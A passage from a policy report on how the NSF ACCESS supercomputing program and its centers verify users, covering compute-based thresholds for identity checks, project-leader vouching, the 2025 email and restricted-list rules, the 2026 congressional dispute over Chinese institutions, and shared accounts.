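Larger American awards are also far below the threshold. ACCESS has capped its Accelerate tier, the largest with a fixed limit, at 3 million credits. A GPU-hour uses many credits, but even if it used only one, the award would provide about 4 percent of 10²⁶ operations.

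The whole JUPITER machine could pass the threshold in about four months if it did nothing else. A buyer who acquired 1,700 GPUs at the start of each year under the Diffusion Rule's exception could pass it during the third year, because the limit applied to each year's purchases, not the total.

### The case for an exemption

One argument for an exemption is the small scale of the projects it would cover. It would take about 7,000 projects of 10,000 GPU-hours each to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about frontier AI by checking a student with one such project. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall either far below their proposed threshold or above it.

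That is a good reason to exempt students from a rule about frontier models, but a weaker reason to exempt them from checks against restricted-party lists, which concern the institution a person works for rather than how much computing they use. A barred institute might get valuable engineering results from a small allocation. Egan and Heim also acknowledge that some specialized models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without massive amounts of computing, and they leave those risks to other safeguards.

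Identity checks also cost money. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, according to Egan and Heim, who want to spare small users similar costs. Basic identity checks are much cheaper. At Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes per customer, checking the hypothetical university's 3,000 users would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one employee's time, plus more for each new class of students. Finding out whether a visitor's employer is on a list under another name could take much longer. These costs are a reason to keep checks simple and reuse the university's existing records, but they hardly justify having no checks at all.

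Open science is one argument for lighter checks. If a group plans to publish its results, a barred institute can read them without an account, and heavy checks may put off legitimate collaborators abroad. But an account also provides computing time, which is valuable in itself and can be used for work unrelated to the published project.

### The case against an exemption

An exemption would give people a reason to claim academic status. A provider can easily check that a university is accredited, but it is much harder to check that an account holder still works there, or that a professor's compute job is for the laboratory and not for the professor's startup. The provider could ask the university to confirm both. That would remove much of the problem, but the exemption would then amount to delegating verification to the university.

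Users could also split their work to stay below a threshold. Bank customers did this when the United States made banks report transactions above $10,000, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try something similar. Evading a threshold of 10²⁶ operations this way would be very difficult with academic accounts, because someone would need thousands of allocations and large training runs work best on GPUs with fast connections to one another. A low threshold is much easier to evade. If full checks began at 50,000 GPU-hours, a laboratory could avoid them by spreading 100,000 hours over three projects.

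Governments are also building larger public computers. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy and Nvidia announced Solstice, a planned system at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 chips of a newer generation than the H100. Even if its chips were only as fast as H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Exempting all work on public computers would therefore become riskier as governments build more of them, but exempting small projects would not. Egan and Heim propose that the government review the threshold regularly, partly because better algorithms reduce the computing that a given model needs.

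To apply a threshold, the provider must also know which accounts belong to the same person or organization so that it can add up their use. One person with three accounts under invented names may look like three small users. Providers therefore have to identify customers to some extent even below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with the broader identity rule that President Trump ordered in 2021, so that every cloud customer would face a light check and only the largest would face a full investigation. For universities, the light check could confirm a name and current affiliation, which many already have on record for their students and staff.

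## How NSF's ACCESS program relies on universities and project leaders to vouch for users

ACCESS, which gives US researchers free time on federally funded supercomputers, already uses a form of delegated verification. Universities vouch for users by issuing their logins and email addresses, and project leaders do so by adding them to projects. ACCESS's registration instructions do not mention passports or other identity documents.

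ACCESS succeeded XSEDE, a similar program that ran for 11 years. According to Boerner and colleagues, separate teams handle allocations, user support, operations, metrics and coordination, and an executive council manages the whole program. In March 2026, Eric Adams of Purdue University, who represents the resource providers at council meetings, noted that ACCESS has no systems of its own, according to ACCESS minutes.

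### From registration to a running job

Suppose a new doctoral student at the University of Central Florida (UCF) wants to use her adviser's ACCESS project. She first registers for an ACCESS ID. UCF's *Account Creation for NSF ACCESS* (2025) instructs her to pick UCF from a list and sign in with her campus account. ACCESS then emails her a code, which she enters to show that she controls the address.

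A researcher whose university is not on the list chooses an ACCESS password and confirms her logins with a phone app. This is simple, but ACCESS's *2026-03-24* (2026) reports that council members saw a hurdle in the fact that people at small colleges outside Internet2 cannot log in with their college accounts. Sharon Geva of NSF said she had often heard this complaint, including about students in training courses.

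Next the student fills in her profile. Since fall 2025 ACCESS has required users to give their academic status, country of residence and citizenship, and she enters all three herself. She can choose only an institution that matches her primary email address, according to ACCESS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though she can ask ACCESS to add a missing one. She also accepts the acceptable use policy and must do so again every 12 months. Her ID does not yet give her any computing time.

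Her adviser had already obtained the project. For the smallest type, he needed little more than a title, an abstract and a CV of up to three pages. According to ACCESS's *Get Your First Project*, most applicants hear back by the next business day. After the center's staff reviewed whether a particular machine suited the work, he exchanged some of the project's credits for time on it.

To add the student, the adviser types her ACCESS ID into the project's web page and ticks the machines she may use. According to ACCESS's *How-To*, he can also name an allocation manager to add and remove users for him. The center sets up her local account, usually within a few days, and she can then log in and submit a job. Her adviser can see how much computing each user has consumed.

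| Step | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The university (if she uses its login) and ACCESS | That she can use the campus login and the mailbox |
| Profile | ACCESS | That her email address matches the institution she names |
| Project request | ACCESS, plus a review committee for large requests | The leader's eligibility and the research |
| Exchange of credits | The center | Whether the machine suits the work |
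| Joining the project | The project leader | That the ID is hers and that no research security rule bars her |
| Local account | The center | Whatever its own rules require |

According to ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026), the program planned to change the process for users at foreign institutions at the end of July 2026, replacing the adviser's role with a request to ACCESS staff. This was one of the reforms that followed pressure from Congress.

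The council also wanted centers to vet users themselves. According to ACCESS, members agreed at the council's February 2026 meeting to tell centers not to assume that ACCESS had cleared the people it sent them. Amit Majumdar of the coordination office confirmed a week later that a user added to an ACCESS project gets vetted twice, while someone using a center's discretionary time gets vetted once. The second check is much less useful if the center copies the user's affiliation from the ACCESS profile, because it will repeat any mistake there.

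### Who may lead a project and who may join

Project leaders must be based in the United States. Graduate students need their adviser's support and can lead only the two smaller types of project. ACCESS also accepts leaders from nonprofits, from companies that will publish their results, and from government laboratories that don't already give their staff suitable computers.

Researchers abroad may join a project as long as Americans contribute substantially to the research. The project leader must take a real part in the work and "may not simply serve as a proxy for a foreign researcher". This rule is hard to enforce on a small project. A professor acting as a proxy could submit his own CV and a plausible abstract, then add the foreign colleague later. Usage records might show that the colleague ran every job, but that wouldn't prove a violation, because a doctoral student often runs every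 job on a genuine project.

ACCESS's full policy encourages foreign collaborations, and the attached FAQ welcomes users from known organizations "both within and outside of the U.S." But the FAQ can mislead, because it also counts people "from a country other than the U.S." as unaffiliated and says that unaffiliated people cannot be added to an allocation. Together, those two answers would exclude every collaborator abroad.

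ACCESS examines larger requests more closely. An Explore project can receive up to 400,000 credits, according to ACCESS's *Use credits*, and needs only an abstract. A Discover project can receive up to 1.5 million and needs a one-page description. An Accelerate project can receive up to 3 million and needs a description of three to five pages, which members of a review committee read. Twice a year, the full committee reviews Maximize requests, which have no overall limit.

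The reviewers assess the methods, the research plan, the efficient use of the machine and the fit with any supporting grant. They don't check more closely who the users are. The adviser would add his student to a Maximize project the same way he would to an Explore project, by typing in her ID. The threshold schemes in the previous section would instead make identity checks depend on the amount of computing.

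### What project leaders promise

ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (December 9, 2025) makes project leaders responsible for "properly vetting all people" they add. By adding someone, a leader attests that the ACCESS ID belongs to the intended person. Leaders must also remove users as soon as they are no longer authorized and ensure that no user falls under a research security prohibition from NSF or another federal agency.

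An earlier version of the policy, the *ACCESS Acceptable Use Policy* by Withers (2023), already required project leaders to vet users and vouch for their IDs. It did not specifically require them to remove people who had left or to check for research security prohibitions.

ACCESS does not define proper vetting. The project leader makes the attestation by adding the user, and does not have to look at a document, keep a record or consult anyone. Anyone who breaks the policy can lose access to ACCESS and to the centers' machines, but a leader who vets carelessly faces this penalty only if someone notices.

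### What a professor can know

A professor can vouch quite well for a doctoral student in the same building, because he sees her every week and can ask for her ACCESS ID in person. He has probably never seen her passport, but if she is a paid research assistant, the university had to inspect her identity documents when it hired her.

The professor knows less about a coauthor abroad whom he has met only by email. If someone else has taken over the coauthor's mailbox and sends an ACCESS ID from it, the professor will add an impostor and attest that the ID is correct. A video call would catch most such cases, but ACCESS does not require one.

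The professor usually knows when a student leaves the group but must remember to remove her. Her university may close her campus account, but that will not necessarily lock her out of ACCESS. If she has added recovery addresses to her profile, she can use them to change her password after losing her university mailbox. Users can also link a personal account, such as one from Google, and log in that way, according to ACCESS's *Creating Your Account*. ACCESS can put a person in an "AccessDenied" group, which blocks them from websites that use its recommended login settings, but someone has to tell ACCESS that the student has left.

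Research security prohibitions are the hardest part to check. A professor normally knows a collaborator's main employer and can look it up on the lists if the names match, but may not know about a second appointment and can find out only by asking. NSF itself relies on people to report their own ties. According to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*, leaders and co-leaders of recent NSF grants must certify every year that they are not in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a type of foreign government recruitment scheme that US law treats as a security risk. The ACCESS policy makes a project leader answer for other people's ties as well.

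Some universities have staff who do this kind of work. Texas A&M's *AnSRS4u Visiting Scholars Remote Collaborators and Foreign Persons* (2026) describes a 20-day review for visiting scholars who come directly from China, Iran, Russia and several other countries. The university will not approve remote collaborators located in those countries. ACCESS project leaders should probably ask a similar office at their own university to check collaborators, but the acceptable use policy leaves that decision to them.

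### The email rule of September 2025

ACCESS announced its rule on matching email addresses on September 24, 2025. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) applied the rule to project leaders as well as users and listed Gmail and Yahoo as examples of prohibited domains.

ACCESS told project leaders that it was responding to NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (July 2025). NSF's summary of the notice covers research security training, the annual certification about talent programs, a prohibition on Confucius Institutes (Chinese-funded language and culture centers) and the reporting of foreign funding, but it does not mention email addresses. The email rule may therefore have been largely ACCESS's own way of complying, although Virginia Trueheart of TACC, the Texas supercomputing center, later told the council that NSF meant to disallow Gmail accounts.

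ACCESS did not cancel existing projects, but it refused to process new requests from any project that had even one user with a mismatched email address. One collaborator abroad who still used Gmail could therefore prevent a laboratory from claiming the second half of its credits.

Despite this pressure, about 1,300 people who had run ACCESS jobs in the past year still had a Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo address in March 2026, according to figures Joe White of the metrics team gave the council. Others had addresses that matched no known institution. The council decided to immediately remove users without institutional addresses.

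The switch seems to have caused few problems at TACC, which deactivated accounts with such addresses until their owners corrected them. Trueheart said TACC had publicized the change for two weeks and at first received only about ten requests for help.

A matching address is useful because it shows that the university issued the address and that the user could read the mailbox when the code arrived. Someone with only a Gmail account can no longer claim to work at the University of Texas. Geva told the council that "you can't verify anything with a gmail these days". ACCESS also knows which institution to contact if something goes wrong.

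But a matching address does not prove that a person gave their real name or still belongs to the university. According to the University of Miami's *guest access* page, alumni keep their email accounts, faculty keep theirs for a year after leaving, and other staff lose theirs when they leave. A Miami alumnus could therefore pass the email test years after graduating.

Visiting scholars can also pass the test. Texas A&M gives them a university email account when they arrive, so a scholar on leave from a university on the Entity List could name Texas A&M as their institution.

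### Users associated with listed institutions

On September 30, 2025, NSF told the leaders of the advanced computing systems it funds to immediately bar anyone associated with four government lists from using equipment bought or built with NSF money. ACCESS had already removed eight users because of their affiliations with institutions on the Entity List, according to the minutes of its council meeting that day, *2025-09-30* (2025).

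The next day's notice from ACCESS, which barred users "associated with" listed parties, covered five lists:

- the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which ACCESS had already been applying
- the Commerce Department's Entity List
- companies named under Executive Order 14032, which restricts American investment in Chinese firms with military or surveillance ties
- the Defense Department's 1260H list of Chinese military companies
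- the Defense Department's 1286 list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to research security

ACCESS did not define "associated with", and its policy's wording varies. The policy twice requires collaborators to comply "by not being listed", and an employee of a listed university could truthfully say that he is not listed himself. The attached FAQ uses the broader phrase "associated with". ACCESS evidently applies this broader test to users' employers, since it would otherwise have had no reason to remove the eight users. It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who left a listed university five years ago.

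The terrorism list is even harder to apply, because it names countries. An Iranian doctoral student in Ohio has an obvious connection with Iran but may have no tie to any Iranian institution. The FAQ describes the new restrictions as covering "affiliations with certain international entities", which suggests that citizenship alone should not exclude her. But ACCESS now records users' citizenship, and a cautious center could easily read the rule as excluding her.

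NSF placed this duty on the centers, and ACCESS's December policy placed a similar one on project leaders. Responsibility was still in dispute the following March, when Tom Furlani of the metrics team warned the council that the government would hold ACCESS "ultimately responsible" no matter who had added a barred user. Adams argued that the centers had to take their own steps regardless of what ACCESS did. A separate NSF prohibition on collaborations with barred parties, due to take effect on October 1, 2026, was also expected to affect ACCESS.

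### Researchers without an institution

The 2025 changes also excluded people who have no institution to vouch for them. Retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated scientists, engineers, scholars and educators in the United States may no longer lead or join ACCESS projects. Those already leading projects could keep their existing allocations but not extend or add to them.

A retired American chemist therefore cannot work on her former student's project, but a chemist employed by a university in Brazil can. Freelance statisticians and postdocs between jobs are also excluded. An employee of a small company may lead a project if the company will publish the results.

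Some of these people can get around the rule by obtaining an official appointment. ACCESS accepts adjunct and instructional appointments "or any other official position", so a retired professor whose department gives her an unpaid post and an email address would probably qualify. An independent scholar with no former department is less likely to get such a post.

This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone. The retired chemist could show a passport, and ACCESS could check her name against the restricted-party lists. That would establish her identity more firmly than a university email address does. ACCESS would still have to take her word that she does not work for a barred institute, but a matching email address does not rule out a second employer either. ACCESS excludes people like her mainly because it depends on institutions to vouch for users. It has no other procedure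 for verifying people, and building one for a small group would cost money. ACCESS has not published a count of the people it excluded.

### How TACC and Chameleon compare

TACC also relies on project leaders but is stricter about who can be one. TACC's *Allocations* page limits the role to faculty, research staff and postdocs at US institutions, so a graduate student who could lead a small ACCESS project would need her adviser to lead one at TACC. Users from foreign institutions can join only if a US-based leader invites them. If a leader fails to ensure that users follow the rules, TACC can cancel the allocation immediately.

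TACC staff also review some new accounts themselves before activating them. TACC deactivates any account that goes unused for 120 days. To reactivate it, the owner must request an activation link and set up two-factor login again. This rule closes forgotten accounts, but not the account of a former student who keeps logging in.

Chameleon, an NSF-funded cloud for computer science experiments, restricts who can lead projects because leaders "carry significant responsibility for the users on their projects", according to its *PI eligibility* page. At universities, it generally accepts only faculty and research staff in supervisory positions. But it is more open than ACCESS to researchers abroad, allowing a limited number of people at foreign research institutions to lead projects if they actively collaborate with scientists in the United States. ACCESS considers project leaders based abroad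 only in rare cases, when they are researchers at the overseas campuses of American universities.

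## The 2026 dispute over Chinese institutions and NSF supercomputers

On January 15, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked NSF to cut all Chinese institutions off from ACCESS. He wrote that Chinese military universities had obtained accounts and logins for American supercomputers. By May, NSF had closed some users' accounts and told ACCESS to start checking foreign collaborators itself. But Moolenaar's evidence was much weaker than his claims, and NSF does not seem to have published the facts needed to settle the matter.

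### Moolenaar's claims and demands

In his letter to NSF's interim director (House Select Committee on China, 2026), Moolenaar wrote that a review of public information had found many institutions with approved ACCESS accounts on US restricted-party lists. He named the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities, including Beihang, with close ties to China's defense industry. He also named USTC as one of several institutions that China's defense industry regulator helps to run.

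Moolenaar also argued that Chinese institutions might get around export controls by using restricted chips remotely, for simulations or AI training, instead of buying them. ACES, a computing cluster at Texas A&M University that ACCESS users can apply to use, includes Nvidia H100 chips, which exporters need a license to send to China.

Remote use of a chip does not currently count as an export, so the gap in the law is real. Simulation is a more plausible worry than training a frontier model, because even ACCESS's largest capped award provides only a small fraction of the computing that such training needs. The government's position on chips was also shifting. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing*, the Trump administration had moved to permit some controlled sales to China of the H200, a version of the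 H100 with more memory.

Moolenaar first urged NSF to revoke access for "all Chinese entities". He later asked it to review every institution based in China and, "at a minimum", to revoke access for those on a restricted list. Under this narrower demand, a chemist at an unlisted Chinese university could keep access.

He also asked NSF to answer three questions by February 6:

- Which Chinese entities had ACCESS login credentials?
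- Which had approval to use computers, and through which projects, allocations and centers?
- Had any Chinese entity or individual received access while someone in the United States was waiting for computing time?

The committee would have had little need to ask the second question if its review had found Chinese institutions using the computers. The answer to the third was almost certain to be yes, because "individual" could include a Chinese doctoral student in Ohio and there is often a wait for the biggest awards. When reviewers of the largest requests recommend much more time than the machines can provide, ACCESS scales the awards down. A yes would therefore be weak evidence about institutions in China.

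### What the login page shows

Moolenaar's main evidence was a screenshot of the ACCESS login page, with a caption describing "Approved Identity Accounts". A footnote linked to the CILogon page where users pick their home institution. But a university appears on that page because it has registered a login system, not because NSF has approved its staff to use anything.

The screenshot is reasonable evidence that the login page recognized Chinese military universities. An engineer at the National University of Defense Technology could probably have used a university login to register for an ACCESS ID. The screenshot is not evidence that any engineer there did so, and anyone who did would still have needed a project and an account at a center before running a job.

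| Event | Who would have a record | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese university's login system joined the list | CILogon | Yes |
| Someone there registered for an ACCESS ID | ACCESS | No |
| A project leader added that person | ACCESS | No |
| A center opened a local account | The center | No |
| The person ran jobs | The center and, for its own projects, usually ACCESS | No |

The committee's evidence covers only the first row. Outsiders can't fill in the others because all ACCESS publishes about a project is its title, abstract and award, and its leader's name and institution.

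Moolenaar explained in his letter that a researcher abroad cannot lead an ACCESS project. He was therefore wrong to write later in the letter that the credentials let Chinese institutions "apply for compute time". The realistic route was through an American professor who added a Chinese colleague to an existing project.

An ACCESS ID has limited use even without a project. In February a participant in the program's executive council worried about services that ACCESS itself offers, such as Pegasus, a tool for running scientific workflows. According to ACCESS, a colleague replied that people could not use these services to log in to the supercomputers.

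His proposed remedy has a similar problem, because NSF cannot revoke a login that a Chinese university issued. ACCESS could presumably hide the university on its login page, but people whose institutions are not listed can register with an ACCESS password instead. To keep someone out, ACCESS has to block their ACCESS ID or keep them off projects, or the center has to refuse them an account.

The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. A Nextgov/FCW reporter typed "China" into the login page and saw dozens of Chinese institutions. Six days after the letter, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wrote in *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026) that numerous Chinese universities had "standing access" and that the reporter had verified this. But the reporter had looked at the same list as the committee,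 so the check provided no new evidence about accounts or use. FDD opened its brief with the possibility that the United States had paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research, although it conceded further down that the extent of the universities' access was unclear.

The committee did not cite some better evidence. The eight users whom ACCESS had removed by the end of September 2025 had ties to institutions on the Entity List, though not necessarily Chinese ones, so project leaders and centers had not kept all such people out. There was also good reason to worry about the National University of Defense Technology in particular, because Nextgov/FCW reported that the American company Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling chip design tools to Chinese front companies tied to that university.

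### The accounts that NSF closed

NSF does not appear to have replied publicly to Moolenaar's questions. On January 26, NSF officials told ACCESS's coordination office that Congress had asked them for information and that they were discussing the letter with Congress, according to the minutes in ACCESS's *2026-01-26* (2026). Attendees also discussed people who had previously gone through special approvals or appeals involving the Department of Energy and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. NSF wanted details of these cases, perhaps because a user who looked ineligible might have had permission.

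According to ACCESS minutes, the allocations team confirmed on February 24 that it had removed the account IDs "associated with a list". The team expected no new cases because safeguards were already in place. The minutes do not identify the list or give the number of IDs.

On May 5, 2026, the House Select Committee on China reported in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* that NSF had identified "a number of ineligible users" and immediately terminated their accounts. The committee did not say how many users there were, name any institutions or offer evidence that any of these people had run a job.

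"Ineligible" is also a broad term in ACCESS, covering both a retired American chemist and an employee of a Chinese military university. In March the council's minutes mentioned "many many users with incomplete information or ineligible status", and ACCESS gave generic email domains as an example. The committee's statement would be true even if most of the closed accounts belonged to researchers who had registered with Gmail, though the committee was presumably writing about people with ties to restricted institutions.

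NSF could probably clear this up without much work. ACCESS can already count how many people with personal email addresses have run jobs in the past year, so it can evidently connect usage to user records. The same search by institution would show how much computing the closed accounts had used, on which machines and for whose projects. It would miss some people who got their time directly from a center, but it would answer most of Moolenaar's second question. Until NSF publishes such figures, outsiders can't tell how much American computing, if any, Chinese military universities used.

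### What NSF asked ACCESS to do

On February 19, five weeks after the letter, ACCESS received a request from NSF for three plans, all due within two weeks. The first was a plan for checking international users before ACCESS approves a project. According to ACCESS, it had to include at least:

- a declaration by the project leader, for every type of allocation, of whether the project will include international users
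- the names and affiliations of all those users, with a justification for including them
- the leader's attestation that they meet ACCESS's eligibility rules
- verification by ACCESS that they do

Under the second plan, for continued oversight, project leaders would recertify each international user's affiliation every year and justify again why the project needs that person. ACCESS would also send NSF a list of these users every six months.

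The third plan was to require the people and affiliations that ACCESS has on file for a project to match the active accounts at the centers. ACCESS and the centers first had to agree on what an "active" account is.

The biggest change is the verification by ACCESS, which previously did not have to review collaborators before project leaders added them. NSF's request covers where people work and whether they are barred. NSF did not ask for passports or any other identity proofing, so ACCESS is left to rely on a login and an email address to establish who people are.

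The request also covers far more people than those at the institutions in Moolenaar's letter. Council members observed in March that the requirements had been extended from countries of concern to all international users. The case for this is that restricted-party lists include organizations in many countries, and that ACCESS avoids having to decide which countries are suspicious. But the check relies on each user's recorded home institution, so it can miss a foreign visitor who registers with an American university's address.

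According to ACCESS, NSF let it choose the method but would not relax the requirements. After reviewing the plan in March, NSF made one addition, asking for affiliations "down to sub unit level". A university can be unlisted while one of its laboratories is listed, and a profile with only the university's name would not show whether the user belongs to that laboratory.

### Adding a collaborator under the new framework

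Suppose a professor in Florida wants a colleague at a Brazilian university to run climate simulations on her ACCESS project. Under the plan the council approved on March 3, only ACCESS's allocations staff can add him to the project, which she could previously do herself.

The professor submits the collaborator's name, email address, affiliation and ACCESS ID, and explains why the project needs him. Staff then review the request. In February, they were checking institutions by hand against the Consolidated Screening List. If staff approve the collaborator, the center is supposed to check him again before opening his account. A year later, the professor has to confirm that the collaborator still works at the same university and is still needed.

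The two checks could catch different problems. ACCESS staff see the professor's explanation and can see whether the same person appears on other projects. The center knows its own machine and may have stricter rules. Texas A&M, for example, refuses to approve remote collaborators located in China, though it is unclear whether this applies to people who reach ACES through ACCESS. If the colleague has an undisclosed second post at a listed institute, neither check is likely to reveal it.

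ACCESS and the centers have also been working from different instructions. Council members wanted both to use the same list of institutions, and one suggested that NSF certify it. According to ACCESS, the allocations team replied that a single list was not feasible because NSF was telling the two groups slightly different things. ACCESS had to build a whole system for international users, while the centers had to manage people on particular lists. A center could therefore reject someone ACCESS had approved, and the professor would have to work out where to dispute the decision.

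### Problems in the user records

The council's minutes are the best public source on how the checks might work in practice. They are informal notes, and ACCESS has not published the working figures in them as statistics.

At the March 3 meeting, the allocations team reported over 700 international users whom ACCESS could disable immediately. It is unclear whether this was every international user or only those with faulty records. Either way, it is not a count of Chinese users, barred users or accounts that NSF closed. The meeting's other figure, about 1,300 recent users with personal email addresses, includes Americans and probably overlaps with the 700.

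Institutions' names are hard to match because sources write them differently. Moolenaar wrote about the "National University of Defense Technology", while Nextgov/FCW and FDD called it the "National University of Defense and Technology". An exact-match search would treat these as two universities. Looser matching would link the two names but also flag unrelated universities with similar names, which someone would have to check by hand. Asking for departments and laboratories adds thousands more names.

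Users whom centers add directly pose a separate problem. One council member insisted that all user management had to go through ACCESS, although ACCESS cannot force centers to comply. TACC, the Texas center, had started a nightly audit that compares records and reports mismatches to ACCESS, but such audits work only if centers cooperate. Some centers send ACCESS only records of past usage, so it would learn about an unknown user only after the jobs had run.

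The centers had difficulty defining "active." Their definitions were on the agenda for February 26, according to ACCESS's *RP Forum Meeting* (2026), and they had nearly settled on one by mid-March. Under TACC's 120-day limit on unused accounts, a student who takes five months off may be inactive at TACC but still belong to an ACCESS project. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because a barred user whom ACCESS removes from a project may still be able to log in if the center leaves the account open.

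People who change employers are the hardest to track. A postdoc at an American university might join a project in January, move to a listed university abroad in March and keep the old email account. ACCESS would still have the postdoc on file as a domestic user, so the yearly recertification that NSF requested, which covers only international users, would miss the move. The allocations team was considering recertifying everyone, which would catch the move the following January if the project leader knew about it and reported it. Even then, a barred person would have had an account for ten months.

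### From the March plan to the present

The council's minutes give several start dates. By March 17, ACCESS had sent its plan to NSF and was aiming to have the new system ready between July and September, according to ACCESS's *2026-03-17* (2026). A week later, NSF told the council not to delay implementation and mentioned April 1 as the start date. Most likely, some rules began in April and the software came later.

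Little changed for project leaders at first. At the meeting on March 24, more than two months after Moolenaar's letter, someone asked whether a project leader could still add people from anywhere fairly easily. The allocations team said yes, as long as those people registered for an ACCESS ID first.

ACCESS planned to clean up its user records in April. It would email users with personal email addresses, give them a week, remind them and then shut off their accounts. ACCESS's April 7 minutes, *2026-04-07* (2026), list an update on vetting and on fixing accounts that broke the rules, but give no result. By late May, the ACCESS policy page stated that the program was terminating accounts with restricted international associations.

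On May 5 the committee praised NSF and wrote that the agency had already "implemented" stricter disclosure, mandatory certifications and stronger verification. But on July 21 ACCESS was still preparing to put its framework for international users into production at the end of that month. Staff were probably applying some of the rules by hand by May, but the committee seems to have described the system as finished while ACCESS was still building it.

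It is unclear whether the framework started on time. The minutes of the program's August 17 meeting with NSF, ACCESS's *2026-08-17* (2026), list no critical or overdue items but don't mention the framework. ACCESS does not seem to have published a launch announcement, a count of the users it has checked or any of the six-monthly lists. According to ACCESS, the council concluded on July 21 that NSF's wider ban on collaboration with listed institutions, due on October 1, mostly spelled out changes it had already made.

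The program may not last long in its present form. Its funding year ends on April 30, and in February the centers were asking what would happen if new organizations took over in April 2027 or if the program ended with no successor. The ACCESS teams spent the summer drafting plans and budgets for a sixth year. If another organization takes over, it will need the records of who vouched for each international user and when, or project leaders will have to vouch for those users again.

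### Did the oversight work?

Moolenaar said in May that NSF's actions "demonstrate that strong oversight works". He has a fair case that oversight sped up the response. ACCESS had required matching email addresses since September 2025, yet over five months later many people with personal addresses were still registered. The council was clearly thinking about Congress when it agreed on March 3 to remove them. One member asked whether the program could defend itself if a newspaper wrote about the problem. Another imagined the government asking, "why should we fund you if you can't control your systems".

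His claim to have uncovered the problem is weaker. NSF had given the centers its order, and the eight users had been removed, more than three months before he wrote. TACC had begun requiring institutional addresses nine days before the letter. NSF did not mention the committee in its February request, though the timing makes a connection very likely. The committee probably sped up a slow cleanup, and it pushed NSF to stop letting project leaders decide alone about foreign collaborators. That practice was a real weakness, though a screenshot of a login page was poor evidence of it.

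The new checks themselves seem to require little staff time. At Commerce's figure of 20 minutes per customer, checking 700 people would take about 233 hours, or six weeks of one employee's time. Tracing a foreign laboratory through several translations of its name would take longer, and the work recurs every year. ACCESS must also build the software, answer users' questions and handle requests to add missing institutions.

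Delay probably matters more to researchers. ACCESS can approve a small project by the next business day, but NSF wants international users verified before approval, so one collaborator in Nairobi could hold up a laboratory in Florida. The lab's professor could avoid the wait by leaving the collaborator off the project and running the collaborator's jobs himself. That is worse for security, because ACCESS has no record of the collaborator.

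In March, NSF also asked the council to consider a future rule that would make this worse by barring a project from adding an international user later if it could meet its goals without that person. Research collaborations often begin halfway through a project, when someone abroad reads a preprint and offers a better method. Under such a rule, a careful professor would either list every foreign colleague she might need or stop looking for new ones.

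The council considered the effect on users. When the allocations team asked whether disabling 700 people at once was good user support, another member replied that nobody was owed access and that people simply had to verify themselves and follow the rules. Both views were reasonable. TACC's similar change had gone smoothly, but a researcher on fieldwork could easily miss ACCESS's one-week deadline and lose an account in the middle of a long series of simulations. Disabling an ACCESS ID may also affect systems outside the program. A council member from a regional computing consortium that uses ACCESS IDs was trying to find out whether people whose IDs ACCESS had disabled could still log in to the consortium's portal.

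How these burdens compare with the benefits depends mostly on how many users the later closures affected, which NSF has not published. The eight users whom ACCESS removed in 2025 would be about 1 percent of 700. If the later closures affected a similar number, searching existing records by institution would probably have found most of them without giving project leaders new duties. If NSF found dozens of people who had been running jobs for Chinese military universities, the case for reviewing every foreign collaborator in advance would be much stronger.

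The new records will become more useful if the lists of barred institutions grow, because an up-to-date list of international users and their laboratories would let ACCESS quickly find anyone who became ineligible. In October 2026, Moolenaar asked the Defense Department to add 58 Chinese schools, including Tsinghua University, and 62 Chinese technology laboratories to its 1286 list, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. ACCESS bars anyone associated with an institution on that list, so if the department agrees, a Tsinghua chemist who passed every check in September would become ineligible. Each addition would also bring NSF closer to excluding every institution in China, as Moolenaar requested in January.

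## Accounts shared by many people: science gateways, classes and laboratory groups

ACCESS's 2026 reforms are about researchers who have their own ACCESS IDs, but many other people use supercomputers through someone else's account. For example, a biologist can upload DNA sequences to a website that analyzes them on a supercomputer, and the center that runs the machine may see only the website's account.

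Whether anyone can trace such a job to a person depends on how people share the account.

| Arrangement | What the machine's owner sees | Can anyone trace a job to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Science gateway: a website that runs jobs for its users through one community account | The gateway's name, and often an identifier for the user | Usually, if the gateway keeps good records |
| Class account with a single login | The name of the class or teacher | No, only to the class |
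| Laboratory login shared against the rules | The account holder's name | No, and the records may point to the wrong person |
| University's master cloud account with separate users | The university's name and a label for each user | Usually, but only with the university's help |

Of these shared accounts, laboratory logins are the hardest to investigate. A gateway's account name shows that someone else submitted the job, so the center knows to ask who it was. But when a postdoc uses a professor's login, the center's records name the professor and look complete.

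### Laboratories, classes and master cloud accounts

ACCESS prohibits people from sharing their accounts, passwords or login codes. It allows special-purpose accounts for gateways, but the people who run those accounts may not share their access either. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a supercomputing center at a US national laboratory, forbids group accounts and requires a passcode token for remote logins, according to its user agreement (ALCF, 2026).

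Tokens make it harder to share an account, because a student needs a current code as well as the professor's password, but the professor can read the code out over the phone. ACCESS's plan to review every foreign collaborator gives professors a new reason to share their logins, since a borrowed login works immediately.

A teacher can avoid a shared login by requesting a separate ACCESS project for a class and adding each student to it. ACCESS says the project normally ends with the course so that centers can close unused accounts before they become a security risk. Schoolteachers can also get these projects, and some of their students will be too young to have photo ID. However, every student has to register. ACCESS reports that at a council meeting in March 2026, John Towns of the coordination office thought this was too hard for a class of 30.

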